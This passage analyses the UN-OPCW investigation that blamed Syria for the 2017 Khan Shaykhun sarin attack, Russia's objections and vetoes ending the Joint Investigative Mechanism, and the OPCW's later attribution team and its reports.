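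Two videos filmed from different places between 6.42 and 6.52 a.m. showed plumes rising over the town, and both captured the sound of an aircraft. None of the plumes came from the crater. The videos therefore showed an air attack at about the right time, but not the sarin bomb itself.

Evidence about the aircraft was less complete. France and the United States said that a Syrian Su-22, a Soviet-designed attack aircraft, had flown from Shayrat airbase and passed over Khan Shaykhun at 6.37 and 6.46. The Mechanism obtained another map, which showed an aircraft coming no closer than about five kilometres. A Syrian pilot admitted flying that morning but said he had stayed seven to nine kilometres away and dropped ordinary bombs on a different target. The government said that a second pilot was missing in action. A weapons expert advised that a bomb could have reached the town from those distances,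 depending on the aircraft's height, speed and flight path. But the panel admitted that it had no specific information confirming whether a Su-22 from Shayrat had attacked the town.

The chemical analysis was the most original part of the inquiry. Syria made sarin by the binary route, mixing methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF) with an alcohol shortly before use. In 2014, the OPCW kept samples of DF from Syria's declared stockpile before the stockpile was destroyed. The Mechanism commissioned a laboratory to compare the impurities in five of these samples with those in the samples from Khan Shaykhun.

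All five stockpile samples and the Khan Shaykhun samples contained phosphorus hexafluoride. Tests showed that making DF with hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas that is difficult to handle, produces this impurity, while making it with another commonly used ingredient does not. The impurity does not form in storage, and distilling the DF does not remove it. Two of the five stockpile samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. When the laboratory made sarin from DF with that impurity, two further groups of by-products appeared, and the Khan Shaykhun samples contained both. The panel concluded that the DF used to make the Khan Shaykhun sarin had very probably come from Syria's stockpile, but added that this did not show who had released the sarin.

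The report's supporting argument that lingering sarin pointed to a large bomb is weaker than it looks. Sarin was reportedly still present at the crater ten days after the attack, which the Syrian government took as a sign of a badly designed ground device holding 25 litres. In the panel's example, a bomb would release 150 to 250 litres and leave 10 to 15 per cent of it on the ground, or 15 to 37.5 litres. A 25-litre device would match the low end of that range if it left 60 per cent of its contents on the ground. The panel did not estimate how much such a device would leave, although its own modellers had said that a ground charge leaves more on the ground than a bomb holding the same quantity.

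On 26 October 2017 the panel reported that it was "confident" the Syrian Arab Republic was responsible. Mulet told the Security Council that there were still gaps in the findings. The investigators had not established for certain what type of aircraft dropped the bomb or where it had taken off, and they had not identified anyone within the government. Their confidence came from the combination of evidence. The experts' analysis of the crater and the laboratory's analysis of the sarin were independent, and both pointed to the Syrian government.

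### Russia's objections

Safronkov told the Council that a court would find it absurd if investigators had never been to the scene of the crime. The panel had explained in its seventh report why it did not go. The crater had been disturbed and later filled with concrete, the Nusrah Front controlled the town, fighting and air strikes posed a risk, and a visit could have endangered people who had helped the inquiry. Safronkov replied that UN security officials had already agreed on access with the groups in control. Mulet answered that the same officials had warned that risks would remain under any such arrangement. The objection has some merit, because the panel itself thought a visit would have been valuable. Investigators might have found new witnesses or taken comparison samples. But they could not have seen the crater as it was on the morning of the attack, and the case depended mainly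 on its condition then.

Russia also complained that the team had visited Shayrat airbase in October 2017 without testing for sarin. The base covers about ten square kilometres, and Mulet said that a single munition was unlikely to have left a trace that anyone could find without knowing where to look. More thorough investigators might have tested anyway. But the complaint is a weak defence of Syria, because finding no sarin six months after the attack would not have cleared anyone, and finding some would have made the case against the government much stronger.

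The complaint about chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence since its collection, was partly correct. Unidentified people had removed the munition remnants from the crater, and the panel conceded that this reduced their value as proof. Nobody had recovered a tailfin. One victim's blood tested negative for sarin while the urine tested positive for a breakdown product, which medical experts called impossible. The panel attributed this to contamination during sampling. These faults weaken the evidence from the remnants much more than the chemical evidence. Mulet told the Security Council that the Fact-Finding Mission had received samples from both the Syrian government and non-governmental organisations, and that the laboratories had found the same markers in them. Safronkov suggested that some of the samples might have come from outside Khan Shaykhun, but that cannot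 explain why the government's own samples matched its stockpile.

He then suggested that someone had copied the Syrian recipe to compromise Damascus. Mulet said that reproducing the same mixture of markers would be very difficult even for someone who knew its exact composition. Syria's ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, suggested that the Americans might have kept some of the DF they were meant to destroy at sea in 2014. Neither man produced evidence for these theories. The chemistry alone could not rule out that another party had obtained Syrian DF, so the panel also needed evidence about the crater and the aircraft.

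Russia said the investigators had relied on opposition sources, above all the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service in opposition-held areas that Safronkov linked to the Nusrah Front. Much of the evidence did come from such people, who lived there and reached the victims first. The panel had acknowledged in 2016 that witnesses independent of rescuers, medics and monitoring groups were hard to find. But it examined their evidence critically, and had left five of its first nine cases open, partly because opposition material was unreliable. In its seventh report, it noted that rescuers at Khan Shaykhun had claimed to detect sarin with a device not known to be able to do so, and that someone had taken a sample from a muddy puddle. It also used flight records and a pilot's account from the Syrian side.

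Russia's strongest objection to the medical evidence concerned hospital admission times. Of the 247 patient records the Mechanism received, 57 gave admission times of 6.00, 6.20 or 6.40 a.m., which the panel said was before the attack. Other records showed patients at a hospital 125 kilometres away by 7 a.m. The panel admitted that it had not investigated these discrepancies and could not say whether staging or poor record-keeping explained them. Safronkov argued that nearly a quarter of the patients was too many to be clerical errors.

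He was right that the panel should have looked into this before declaring itself confident. But the records are weak evidence of a staged attack. The panel estimated that the sarin release began between 6.30 and 7.00, so the 6.40 entries are suspiciously early but may still have come after it. A patient who arrived 125 kilometres away at 7 a.m. would have had to leave well before the attack, whether the sarin came from a bomb or from a container. A simpler explanation for such entries is that overwhelmed hospitals wrote down the wrong times. The panel also acknowledged that someone might have exaggerated events for the media, which could affect the number of victims but not the origin of the sarin.

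Russia's most serious technical argument concerned the flight path. Safronkov said that the aircraft's recorded track ran parallel to the town, so an unguided bomb would have had to leave the track almost at a right angle to hit the town. A bomb could have covered the distance. Ignoring air resistance, one released at 4,000 metres and 200 metres per second falls for about 29 seconds and travels nearly six kilometres forward, but it does so in the direction the aircraft was flying. The panel described one track as a loop, on which the heading keeps changing, but it published neither the track nor its expert's calculation, so outsiders could not check who was right.

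Safronkov overstated his case when he added that none of the witnesses in the report had seen a military aircraft directly over the town, since several said they had seen or heard aircraft flying over it that morning. But the flight evidence does have a gap, which is the main reason to call the finding probable rather than certain. The alternative would require more coincidences, because someone would have had to obtain a large quantity of sarin matching Syria's stockpile, bury pieces of a Syrian bomb deep in a road without leaving signs of digging, and do it on a morning when Syrian aircraft were flying close by.

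Russia and Syria both objected to the hedged language. Ja'afari counted 32 uses of "likely" and "unlikely" and asked how the panel could then be confident. Such wording is reasonable for a panel that needs credible and reliable evidence rather than certainty. His stronger objection was that the army had been advancing when the attack took place and so had no reason to use gas. Mulet told the Council that speculating about motives did not help an investigation, but in 2016 the previous panel had listed motive among its reasons for blaming ISIL at Marea.

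According to *Chemical and biological security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), proving that someone used chemical weapons in Syria was less difficult than presenting findings on responsibility in a way that kept governments from arguing endlessly about whether the conclusions were reasonable and the evidence sufficient.

### Doubts among the elected members

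Some governments criticised the Mechanism's work without rejecting it. At the same Security Council meeting, Egypt's ambassador, Amr Aboulatta, said that the investigation had started months after the attack and that the team had not reached the site. He did not blame the investigators, whose mandate was only to identify those responsible as far as feasible, and he welcomed what they had done within their means. He wanted the Council to find ways to get investigators to future sites quickly and safely, with the greatest possible neutrality.

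Kazakhstan accepted that the report proved the use of sarin but did not find the evidence against the Syrian air force thoroughly convincing. Ethiopia's ambassador, Tekeda Alemu, said that nobody could dismiss the findings, but that they were not definitive. He contrasted the panel's confidence with its admission that it could not confirm an attack by a Su-22 from Shayrat. He also misread a call for further study of earlier sarin attacks as a doubt about the Khan Shaykhun samples. Both countries still wanted the Council to renew the mandate, and Alemu cited the unfinished work as one reason.

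## How was the Mechanism's renewal lost in October and November 2017?

### The renewal of 2016

The Mechanism's mandate had nearly expired a year earlier. By late October 2016 the panel had blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks, and Security Council members were divided over whether and how to continue its work. On 31 October the United States put to a vote a technical extension until 18 November. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2314 (2016)* (2016) records that all fifteen members supported it. Interfax's *UN Security Council extends OPCW-UN Joint Mechanism's mandate* (2016) quotes Churkin, who was presiding over the Council that month, as saying that Russia had "found it possible" to back the short extension.

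Two and a half weeks later, on 17 November 2016, the members unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 2319 (2016)*, which renewed the mandate for another year. (Security Council Report's *Syria* (2017) gives the number as 2318, but the official text has 2319.) The resolution also encouraged the investigators to consult UN counter-terrorism bodies about chemical attacks by non-state actors, a subject that Russia raised repeatedly the following year.

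The delay disrupted the Mechanism's work for several months because it had trouble planning and hiring while its future was uncertain, according to Security Council Report. Uruguay's ambassador, Elbio Rosselli, later told the Council that the Mechanism had needed six months to reorganise and could not operate in that time. Many of its experienced staff had left. It still did some work, since it submitted a report covering the period to 10 February 2017. But the Secretary-General announced Mulet's appointment as its new head only on 27 April, according to the *JIM Fact Sheet* (2017), more than three weeks after the attack on Khan Shaykhun.

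### The vote of 24 October 2017

Western governments cited this experience when they pressed for an early renewal in 2017. The American draft resolution of October would have extended the mandate for a year and did not address the content of the Mechanism's reports. The Council met on 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun was due and more than three weeks before the mandate was to expire.

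Vassily Nebenzia, by then Russia's ambassador, moved to adjourn until 7 November so that members could read and discuss the report first. The procedural motion failed, with four votes in favour, eight against and three abstentions. Eleven members then voted for the draft, Russia and Bolivia voted against it, and China and Kazakhstan abstained.

Each side accused the other of acting politically. According to the United Nations, British ambassador Matthew Rycroft said that linking the mandate to the report was itself political. Rosselli added that the staff needed to know whether they would have jobs in a month. Nebenzia replied that sympathy for the staff was not the Council's concern, and that the sponsors had staged the vote to embarrass Russia.

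Rycroft's principle was the better one, because members who wait to see whom an investigator blames before deciding whether to keep it give it a reason to please them. But the sponsors gained little by insisting on a vote that day if, as Bolivia's ambassador said, they knew Russia would veto the draft. On the other hand, adjourning until 7 November would have left only ten days for negotiations, fewer than the members had needed after the 2016 rollover.

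Russia had not yet ruled out a renewal. Nebenzia said that Russia would accept clear and incontrovertible evidence of guilt, and that the sponsors could resubmit the extension after a calm discussion of the report. Sanders-Zakre also notes in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* that Russia said it might change its position once it had seen the results. The report came out on 26 October and blamed the Syrian government. Five days later Nebenzia sent a letter criticising the lack of site visits, the chain of custody and the investigators' sources. On 2 November Russian officials disputed the findings at a press conference in Moscow.

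### The rival drafts

The United States and Russia circulated competing drafts that same day, and both revised them before the Council voted on 16 November. The final American draft, which France, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom co-sponsored, is in the UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2017). The blog UN Report published the full text of Russia's first version in *Russian draft calls on JIM to "reevaluate earlier assessments, conclusions"* (2017). Nebenzia and Security Council Report described what Russia changed afterwards.

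| | US-led draft, 16 November | Russian draft, 2 November | Russian draft, 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of renewal | 12 months | Until 16 May 2018 | 12 months |
| Earlier findings | Take note of them | Re-evaluate them, especially Sarmin | Re-evaluate Sarmin only |
| Site visits | Investigators decide which are justified and safe | Send teams to Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat | As before |
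| Evidence | Keep the panel's own three standards | Follow the Convention's rules; hold back findings made without a site visit | As before |
| Non-state actors | Exchange information with counter-terrorism bodies | The same, plus two reports on trends | The same, plus reports every three months |

The United States had started at a renewal of 24 months and Russia at six, but both had settled on a length of one year by the time of the vote.

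The United States and Russia also moved closer on the earlier findings, but not close enough to agree. The first American version would have had the Council declare that the Mechanism had "sufficient, credible and reliable evidence" for its conclusions on Umm Hawsh and Khan Shaykhun. In the final version, the Council would only have taken note of the reports, "in particular" the findings of the seventh. The sponsors also kept a reminder of the Council's promise of Chapter VII measures, which Russia is unlikely to have welcomed after its veto in February. Russia dropped its demand for a review of all the earlier findings but still wanted the Mechanism to reopen the Sarmin case, in which the panel itself had called it improbable that a barrel bomb would fall into a ventilation shaft of matching size.

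The Americans wanted to let the investigators decide on site visits, while Russia wanted the Council to order visits to Khan Shaykhun and Shayrat. The American draft called on all parties to pause fighting where the investigators needed access. It also included a provision from Russia's text that the Mechanism should tell the Council when it could not safely reach a site.

The widest disagreement was over evidence. Russia wanted the Mechanism to follow Part XI of the Convention's verification annex, which covers investigations of alleged use and includes taking samples and interviewing witnesses at the site. That standard is reasonable where inspectors can get in. For places they could not reach, paragraph 10 of the first Russian draft asked the Mechanism to "retain" its findings, and those of the Fact-Finding Mission, until a full on-site investigation became possible. Nebenzia told the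 Council on 16 November that the final version had the same rule.

This clause would have changed the Mechanism more than any other. The Mechanism's investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun or Umm Hawsh, so under such a rule they could not have released either finding in the seventh report. The rule would have covered both fact-finding and attribution, and it would have protected ISIL as well as the government. But it would also have let anyone who controlled or bombed the route to a site delay a finding indefinitely, and the Syrian and Russian air forces were bombing opposition territory.

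The drafts differed less on armed groups. Both encouraged the Mechanism to share information with UN counter-terrorism bodies. Russia also wanted regular reports on how these groups were acquiring and using chemical weapons, and wanted every investigation to consider all the information Syria supplied about them.

Security Council Report describes several rounds of negotiation on the American draft but none on the Russian one, which Russia did not ask to discuss. The elected members met regularly but never agreed on a common position. Some thought they were well placed to break the deadlock, while others feared that a third draft would undermine the talks on the American one. At least two members tried to propose a compromise, but neither the United States nor Russia supported it.

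### 16 and 17 November

The meeting of 16 November began with a dispute about the order of voting. Under rule 32 of the Council's procedure, members vote on drafts in the order of submission, so the Russian text should have come first. Nebenzia wanted it second, arguing that going first was a privilege its sponsors could decline and that the Americans had been the first to request a vote. More probably, he wanted Russia to veto the American draft first so that the Russian draft would be the only one left, and members who wanted to save the Mechanism would feel pressure to accept it.

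Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, insisted on the rule. The UN Security Council's verbatim record, *The situation in the Middle East* (2017), shows that Russia's request received three votes in favour and seven against, with five abstentions. Nebenzia then withdrew his draft, and the Council voted on the American one. Eleven members again voted in favour, with Russia and Bolivia against. This time Egypt joined China in abstaining, because Egypt wanted the Council to treat the renewal separately from the contents of the reports.

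Bolivia's ambassador, Sacha Llorentty Solíz, had announced his support for the Russian draft in the first minutes of the meeting. This allowed him to invoke rule 35 and ask for a vote on it after all, so Russia got the voting order it had wanted. Haley accused Bolivia of playing a game, and Llorentty replied that he would not apologise for using the rules. The draft still failed, with only Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan and Russia voting for it, seven members voting against and four abstaining.

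With only four votes in favour, Nebenzia's draft would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it, so he was wrong to say the next day that three of them had "effectively vetoed" it.

During the same meeting Ethiopia's ambassador, Tekeda Alemu, had suggested a technical rollover, and Japan proposed one for 30 days. In that time the Secretary-General would prepare proposals on the Mechanism's structure and methods that reflected members' views. The Council voted soon after 6.20 p.m. on 17 November. Twelve members, including Egypt, voted in favour, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China abstained.

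Haley said that Japan had included a provision "virtually identical" to one in Russia's own text. Both drafts asked the Secretary-General for recommendations on strengthening the Mechanism, but Russia's draft of 2 November also ordered immediate changes. Japan proposed a review instead of such changes, so Russia could reject Japan's draft without contradicting itself.

According to the UN Security Council record, one of Nebenzia's reasons was that the Secretary-General could not possibly write proposals reflecting the views of members who disagreed so completely. This was harder to reconcile with Russia's own draft of the previous day, which, by Haley's account, had also told the Secretary-General to seek recommendations from those members.

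The Mechanism's seventh report gives 16 November as the end of its mandate, while the United Nations' press material gives 17 November. The mandate in fact ended on the later date. On the evening of the 17th, the French ambassador, François Delattre, warned that the Mechanism would dissolve at midnight, and Nebenzia also said it was winding up that day. The earlier date probably comes from counting 17 November 2016 as the first day of the year.

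The members went straight from the vote into private consultations at Sweden's request, but reached no agreement. Sweden had counted about 60 alleged attacks that the OPCW was still examining and could have referred to the Mechanism. Nebenzia said that the Council could still discuss reviving it on the basis of Russia's draft. Ukraine's ambassador, Volodymyr Yelchenko, pointed out that after midnight there would be no mandate left to extend and the members would have to start again.

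Hart, writing for SIPRI, says the mandate expired because the Council could not agree on terms for an extension. This is accurate, but twelve of the fifteen members had agreed on terms for a one-month extension.

### Reform or protection?

Russia says it wanted a better investigator and that Western governments preferred to provoke a veto. The best evidence for this is that Russia voted for resolution 2319 in 2016, when the Mechanism had already blamed Syrian forces for three attacks. If Russia had been determined to block any body that might accuse its ally, it would have used its veto then.

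Russia could also point to its concessions on the length of the renewal and the review of past findings, and to the early vote in October. Nebenzia denied that Russia had refused to talk, saying that its experts had met the Americans at least three times. On 16 November Rycroft and Haley used the failed renewal to argue that Russia could not be trusted in the Syrian peace process. Nebenzia took Rycroft's remarks as proof that the whole exercise was meant to discredit Russia. Some governments outside both camps partly agreed with him. Alemu thought it unwise to blame one state for the deadlock. Kazakhstan's ambassador, Kairat Umarov, sympathised with Russia's concerns about the report, and his country voted for both drafts that day.

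Western governments maintained that Russia would not accept any investigation that blamed Syria, however good the evidence. Rycroft, who was not a neutral witness, said Russian experts had made this abundantly clear in the negotiations. Haley said Russia had told her it had always intended to veto the American draft. Nebenzia confirmed this in the Council ("That is true"), explaining that the draft would have entrenched the Mechanism's errors. His answer shows that Russia had decided against the American text, but not that it would have refused every other one. Russia's handling of its own drafts is more telling. It put them to a vote without negotiating on them, although it knew most members would find them unacceptable. Security Council Report says this led some members to question how serious Russia was about keeping the Mechanism.

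Haley also argued that Russia had found no fault with the Mechanism until it blamed Syria. She exaggerated, because Nebenzia called the finding against ISIL at Umm Hawsh "simply ridiculous". But he did so only at the end of the meeting, after she had made the accusation twice, and he wrongly said that the only evidence was ISIL's past use of mustard gas.

The sponsors' haste can explain the first veto but not the two that followed. Russia had asked for time to read the report, and it got that time before the vote of 16 November. By then it was offering to renew the Mechanism only if findings made without a site visit stayed unpublished, which in practice would have withheld most findings against the Syrian government.

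The last veto is the hardest to reconcile with a wish for reform. Japan's draft would have kept the staff in place while the Secretary-General worked on the methods Russia had criticised, and it did not require Russia to endorse any finding. Russia had voted for a similar extension in 2016, and in 2012 it had wanted one for the UN observers in Syria. Nebenzia replied that no extension was possible until the Council had fixed the Mechanism's basic faults, and that its leaders had discredited themselves over Khan Shaykhun. Russia may well have believed that the methods were bad, but its refusal to give the Mechanism another month is much easier to explain if it wanted to prevent more reports like the one on Khan Shaykhun than if it mainly wanted to repair the Mechanism.

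## How was the work of assigning blame restarted without the Security Council?

### Rival drafts in the Council

Russia was the first to propose a replacement for the Mechanism. On 23 January 2018 it gave Council members a draft that would have set up a United Nations Independent Mechanism of Investigation for one year. Members discussed the draft twice and raised objections, but Russia had made no revisions by early March, when it put the text in final form for a vote, according to Security Council Report. The United States circulated its own draft in late February, using the Russian name for the new body and accepting Russia's requests for reports on armed groups and for investigators from a wide range of countries.

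The main disagreement was over who would assign the blame. The American draft left this to the investigators, as in the old Mechanism, but Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, told the Security Council that it should determine "in a collective decision" who was responsible for each attack. He also said that Council members should approve the investigators and that site visits should be compulsory. The Russian draft also required findings "beyond any reasonable doubt", a far higher standard than the "sufficient" evidence on which the Mechanism had relied.

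Russia would have had more control over this body than over the Mechanism. In 2017 Russia could block the Mechanism's future reports by refusing to extend its mandate, but could not stop it from publishing its conclusion on Khan Shaykhun. If the Council had to decide each case, a permanent member could veto any finding against an ally. The Dutch ambassador, Karel van Oosterom, gave this as one of his reasons for voting against the Russian text.

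On 7 April 2018 a suspected chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, an opposition-held town outside Damascus. The United States added a condemnation of the attack to its draft and asked for a vote on 10 April. To meet some of Russia's concerns, it removed passages that would have required Syria to hand over flight plans and the names of helicopter commanders. Russia vetoed the draft. Twelve members voted in favour, Bolivia also voted against, and China abstained.

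The Russian draft then received six votes in favour and seven against, with two abstentions. Equatorial Guinea, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan voted for both drafts because they cared more about having an investigation than about its terms. A second Russian draft, on the OPCW's fact-finding work in Douma, received only five votes in favour. This made little practical difference because the Fact-Finding Mission did not need the Council's permission to go to Douma.

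Nebenzia called the American proposal an attempt to revive the Mechanism unchanged, which was largely true of its working methods but not of the whole text. He also said that a new body would take months to set up and could not help establish what had just happened in Douma. But the delay was no reason to reject a new body, since the one Russia proposed would have taken as long to set up, and attribution could begin only after the fact-finders had reported. Nebenzia further said that the sponsors wanted a veto as a pretext for bombing Syria. The United States, Britain and France did bomb Syrian military sites on the night of 13 April.

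Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to Council members that he was deeply disappointed and asked them not to give up. Sweden suggested that he write a proposal reflecting members' views within ten days, much as Japan had suggested in November. According to Security Council Report, members did not engage seriously with the idea.

### The vote in The Hague

The OPCW's highest body is the Conference of the States Parties, where each member state has one vote and no veto. If members cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, they can adopt a decision by a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions.

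Britain led the effort to use this route. It had its own reason to strengthen the OPCW after a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, which the British government blamed on Russia. Britain and ten other states asked for a special session of the Conference, the first members had requested since 2002, according to Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018). China, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela opposed the session and questioned the sponsors' motives.

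Thirty states co-sponsored the British draft decision. Its opponents proposed five amendments, none of which received more than 23 votes. On 27 June 2018 the Conference adopted the draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, as McLeish records in *Chemical weapons*, a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook.

The sponsors won 77 per cent of the votes cast for or against. They benefited because no state had a veto and because abstentions did not count towards the required two-thirds majority. If abstentions had counted, 82 votes out of 132 would have been too few. Several of the 24 opponents, including India, South Africa and the Philippines, were not close allies of Syria. Kazakhstan also voted against, although it had supported the American draft in the Security Council eleven weeks earlier.

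The Conference told the Technical Secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria in paragraph 10 of the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018). The Secretariat could investigate any case in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, unless the Mechanism had already issued a report on it. It had to report regularly to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. The Conference set no end date for this work.

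In paragraph 20, members also agreed that any member state investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory could ask the Director-General for experts to help identify those responsible. The investigations under paragraph 10 did not need Syria's consent, but this wider service depends on a request from the state where the attack took place, which a government that gassed its own population would be unlikely to make.

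### The dispute over the Convention

Russia argued that the Conference had no power to take the decision. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to attribute violations, and only an amendment under Article XV of the Convention could create one. The ministry added that attribution was part of the power to take coercive measures against states, and that only the Security Council had that power. Iran said that the Convention gave neither the Director-General nor the Secretariat any right to assign responsibility.

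Russia considered two routes lawful, a Security Council decision or an amendment to the Convention, and it could have blocked the plan on either one. It has a veto in the Council, and a single vote against an amendment defeats it. Russia's legal argument could still be right, because an international organisation has only the powers its members have given it, and the Convention does not expressly say that the OPCW may name attackers.

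The sponsors relied on other parts of the Convention, listed at the start of the decision. Article VIII allows the Conference to take decisions on any matter within the scope of the Convention and makes it responsible for reviewing compliance. The Conference can hardly review compliance with the ban on chemical weapons if it is not allowed to ask who carried out a confirmed sarin attack.

They also cited paragraph 26 of Part XI of the verification annex, which requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to include in their report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. This explains the roundabout wording of the June decision, which tells the Secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. Russia could not easily object to this source, because in November 2017 it had insisted that the Mechanism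 follow Part XI.

The sponsors' reading is convincing for attacks by member states. It is less convincing for armed groups and individuals, who are not parties to the Convention, and establishing where a weapon came from does not by itself show who used it. Russia's argument about coercion is weaker, because the OPCW's investigators can publish findings of fact but cannot punish a state or even formally declare that it has broken the Convention.

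Russia also complained that the Conference had endorsed the Mechanism's findings against Syria even though the OPCW had no authority over the Mechanism. But the OPCW's Executive Council had already made a decision on the Mechanism's reports in November 2016, as the OPCW noted when it later suspended Syria's rights.

### The fight over the budget

The new task did not have to be renewed, but the OPCW needed a 2019 budget to carry it out. The states that had opposed the decision also opposed the budget lines that would pay for the task.

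The Executive Council has 41 members, and its decisions need the support of two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, unlike in the Conference. In October 2018 the draft budget failed by one vote, with 27 in favour, five against and eight abstentions. A Russian alternative received only six votes.

The full Conference took up the budget in November. Russia and Iran forced votes on amendments and lost, and members adopted the budget by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. China and Russia also proposed a working group, open to all members, to review the plans for carrying out the June decision. The group would have given opponents another chance to slow the work down, and the Conference rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30. Members approved a separate fund for the computer systems the new investigators would need.

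That fund was a sensible precaution. Just before the October session, the Dutch government disclosed that its intelligence service had disrupted a Russian operation against the OPCW on 13 April, three days after the votes on Douma in New York. The Dutch defence minister wrote, in a letter quoted by McLeish, that Russian military intelligence officers had been near the organisation's headquarters preparing to hack into its networks. The Director-General said the Secretariat had found no sign that information had been compromised.

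By March 2026, governments had also given or pledged €64 million in voluntary contributions to the OPCW's trust fund for Syria missions, according to its *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). The donors were the European Union and 28 states, not including Russia or China. Such money is harder for opponents to block than the regular budget, but it comes mainly from governments that had already accused Assad. This leaves the OPCW more open to the charge that it serves one side.

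### Five reports, seven attacks

The OPCW gave the task to a new Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in June 2019. The team had published five reports by January 2026. The first covered three attacks on the village of Ltamenah, and each of the others covered one attack.

| Report | Attack | Agent | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force |
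| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State (ISIL) |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

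The team names a perpetrator if it has "reasonable grounds", meaning a sufficient and reliable body of information. This standard is similar to the Mechanism's standard of "sufficient" evidence. The team says other international fact-finding bodies also use "reasonable grounds".

The first report is also relevant to Khan Shaykhun, where the Mechanism had been unable to confirm the type of aircraft or its base. The Su-22 from Shayrat had dropped sarin on nearby Ltamenah only five days earlier. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*, an analysis on a site specialising in chemical and biological weapons, places the attacks on the two towns in the same short period of government strikes. The similar attack on Ltamenah makes the Mechanism's conclusion about Khan Shaykhun more likely, though it does not prove it.

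In the second Ltamenah attack, a helicopter dropped a cylinder through the roof of the village hospital, and the chlorine affected at least thirty people, according to Al-Bab. The team concluded that a military helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on Saraqib at night. The gas spread over a large area and affected at least twelve people, as Global Issues reported in *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (2021). The Syrian foreign ministry dismissed the team's report on Saraqib as fabricated and denied using poison gas in any Syrian town, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

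In its fourth report, the team blamed ISIL for shelling Marea with sulfur mustard. Like the Mechanism before it, the team blamed both the government and one of the government's enemies, although six of its seven findings were against the Syrian air force.

The fifth report, on a chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita, gives the most detail on how the team worked. The Mechanism, which spelled the town's name Kafr Zita, had investigated two earlier attacks there without assigning blame. The OPCW (2026) says the investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, assessed 53 witness statements and considered data from 13 samples. They also consulted nine outside experts, none of whom had worked on the case before.

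The team's main physical evidence was a yellow gas cylinder, which the Fact-Finding Mission had received in April 2017 and kept on OPCW premises. The team considered whether a helicopter had dropped it or someone had planted it to incriminate the government. Under the second theory, either the victims had breathed a chemical released in some other way, or there had been no chemical and they were acting.

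Laboratories examined the corrosion inside the cylinder, the paint and the remains of the brass valve for the effects of chlorine. A trajectory expert and an impact expert assessed how the cylinder could have reached the site, and the team had more than 40,000 possible trajectories simulated. It compared the results with satellite images, videos, weather data and witness accounts, including those of spotters who had tracked aircraft during the war.

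The investigators concluded that a helicopter had taken off from Hama airbase and dropped the cylinder between 7 and 7.40 p.m. The cylinder struck near the ventilation openings of a cave system, about 300 metres from a hospital, then rolled down towards the entrance and released chlorine. The gas injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more. The helicopter was operating under the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit. The team identified the unit's commander, which the Mechanism had not managed to do in its chlorine cases, although the OPCW blacked out his name in the published version.

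The case has weaknesses. The team opened it more than seven years after the attack, when some witnesses had trouble remembering details. The Fact-Finding Mission received the cylinder six months after the attack, so the investigators could not have controlled it from the start. In March 2026 the OPCW added a note explaining that the markings on the cylinder did not indicate its origin or contents. The finding therefore depends on the damage, the chemical evidence and the witness accounts together.

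### Douma and the leaked documents

The investigation of Douma divided the OPCW's inspectors. The Fact-Finding Mission reached the town about two weeks after the attack. It found one gas cylinder over a hole in a roof terrace and another on a bed in a top-floor flat of a different building. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

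Two months later, a group of academics critical of Western policy on Syria published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an experienced OPCW inspector. Henderson compared the condition of the cylinders with the damage around them and thought that someone had more probably placed both cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Later in 2019, WikiLeaks published emails in which a second inspector complained that officials had misleadingly edited an early version of the mission's interim report. It also released notes of a meeting at which toxicologists said that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine.

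Russia and other critics said the documents proved that the OPCW had suppressed evidence of a staged attack. The OPCW investigated the leaks and published the results in February 2020. Its Director-General, Fernando Arias, said the two inspectors had incomplete information because much of the analysis took place after their involvement ended. He also said they had refused to accept that the evidence did not support their views, and he stood by the mission's conclusion.

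The mission consulted other engineers, who thought the damage was consistent with cylinders falling from the air, and an organisation does not have to adopt every internal opinion. But its final report did not mention that one of its inspectors had reached the opposite conclusion, or explain why he was wrong. If it had, the later leak would have done much less harm to its credibility.

The IIT examined the Douma attack again between January 2021 and December 2022. It considered and rejected the theory that someone had staged the scene. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, the IIT found that at least one Tiger Forces helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on two apartment buildings, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name.

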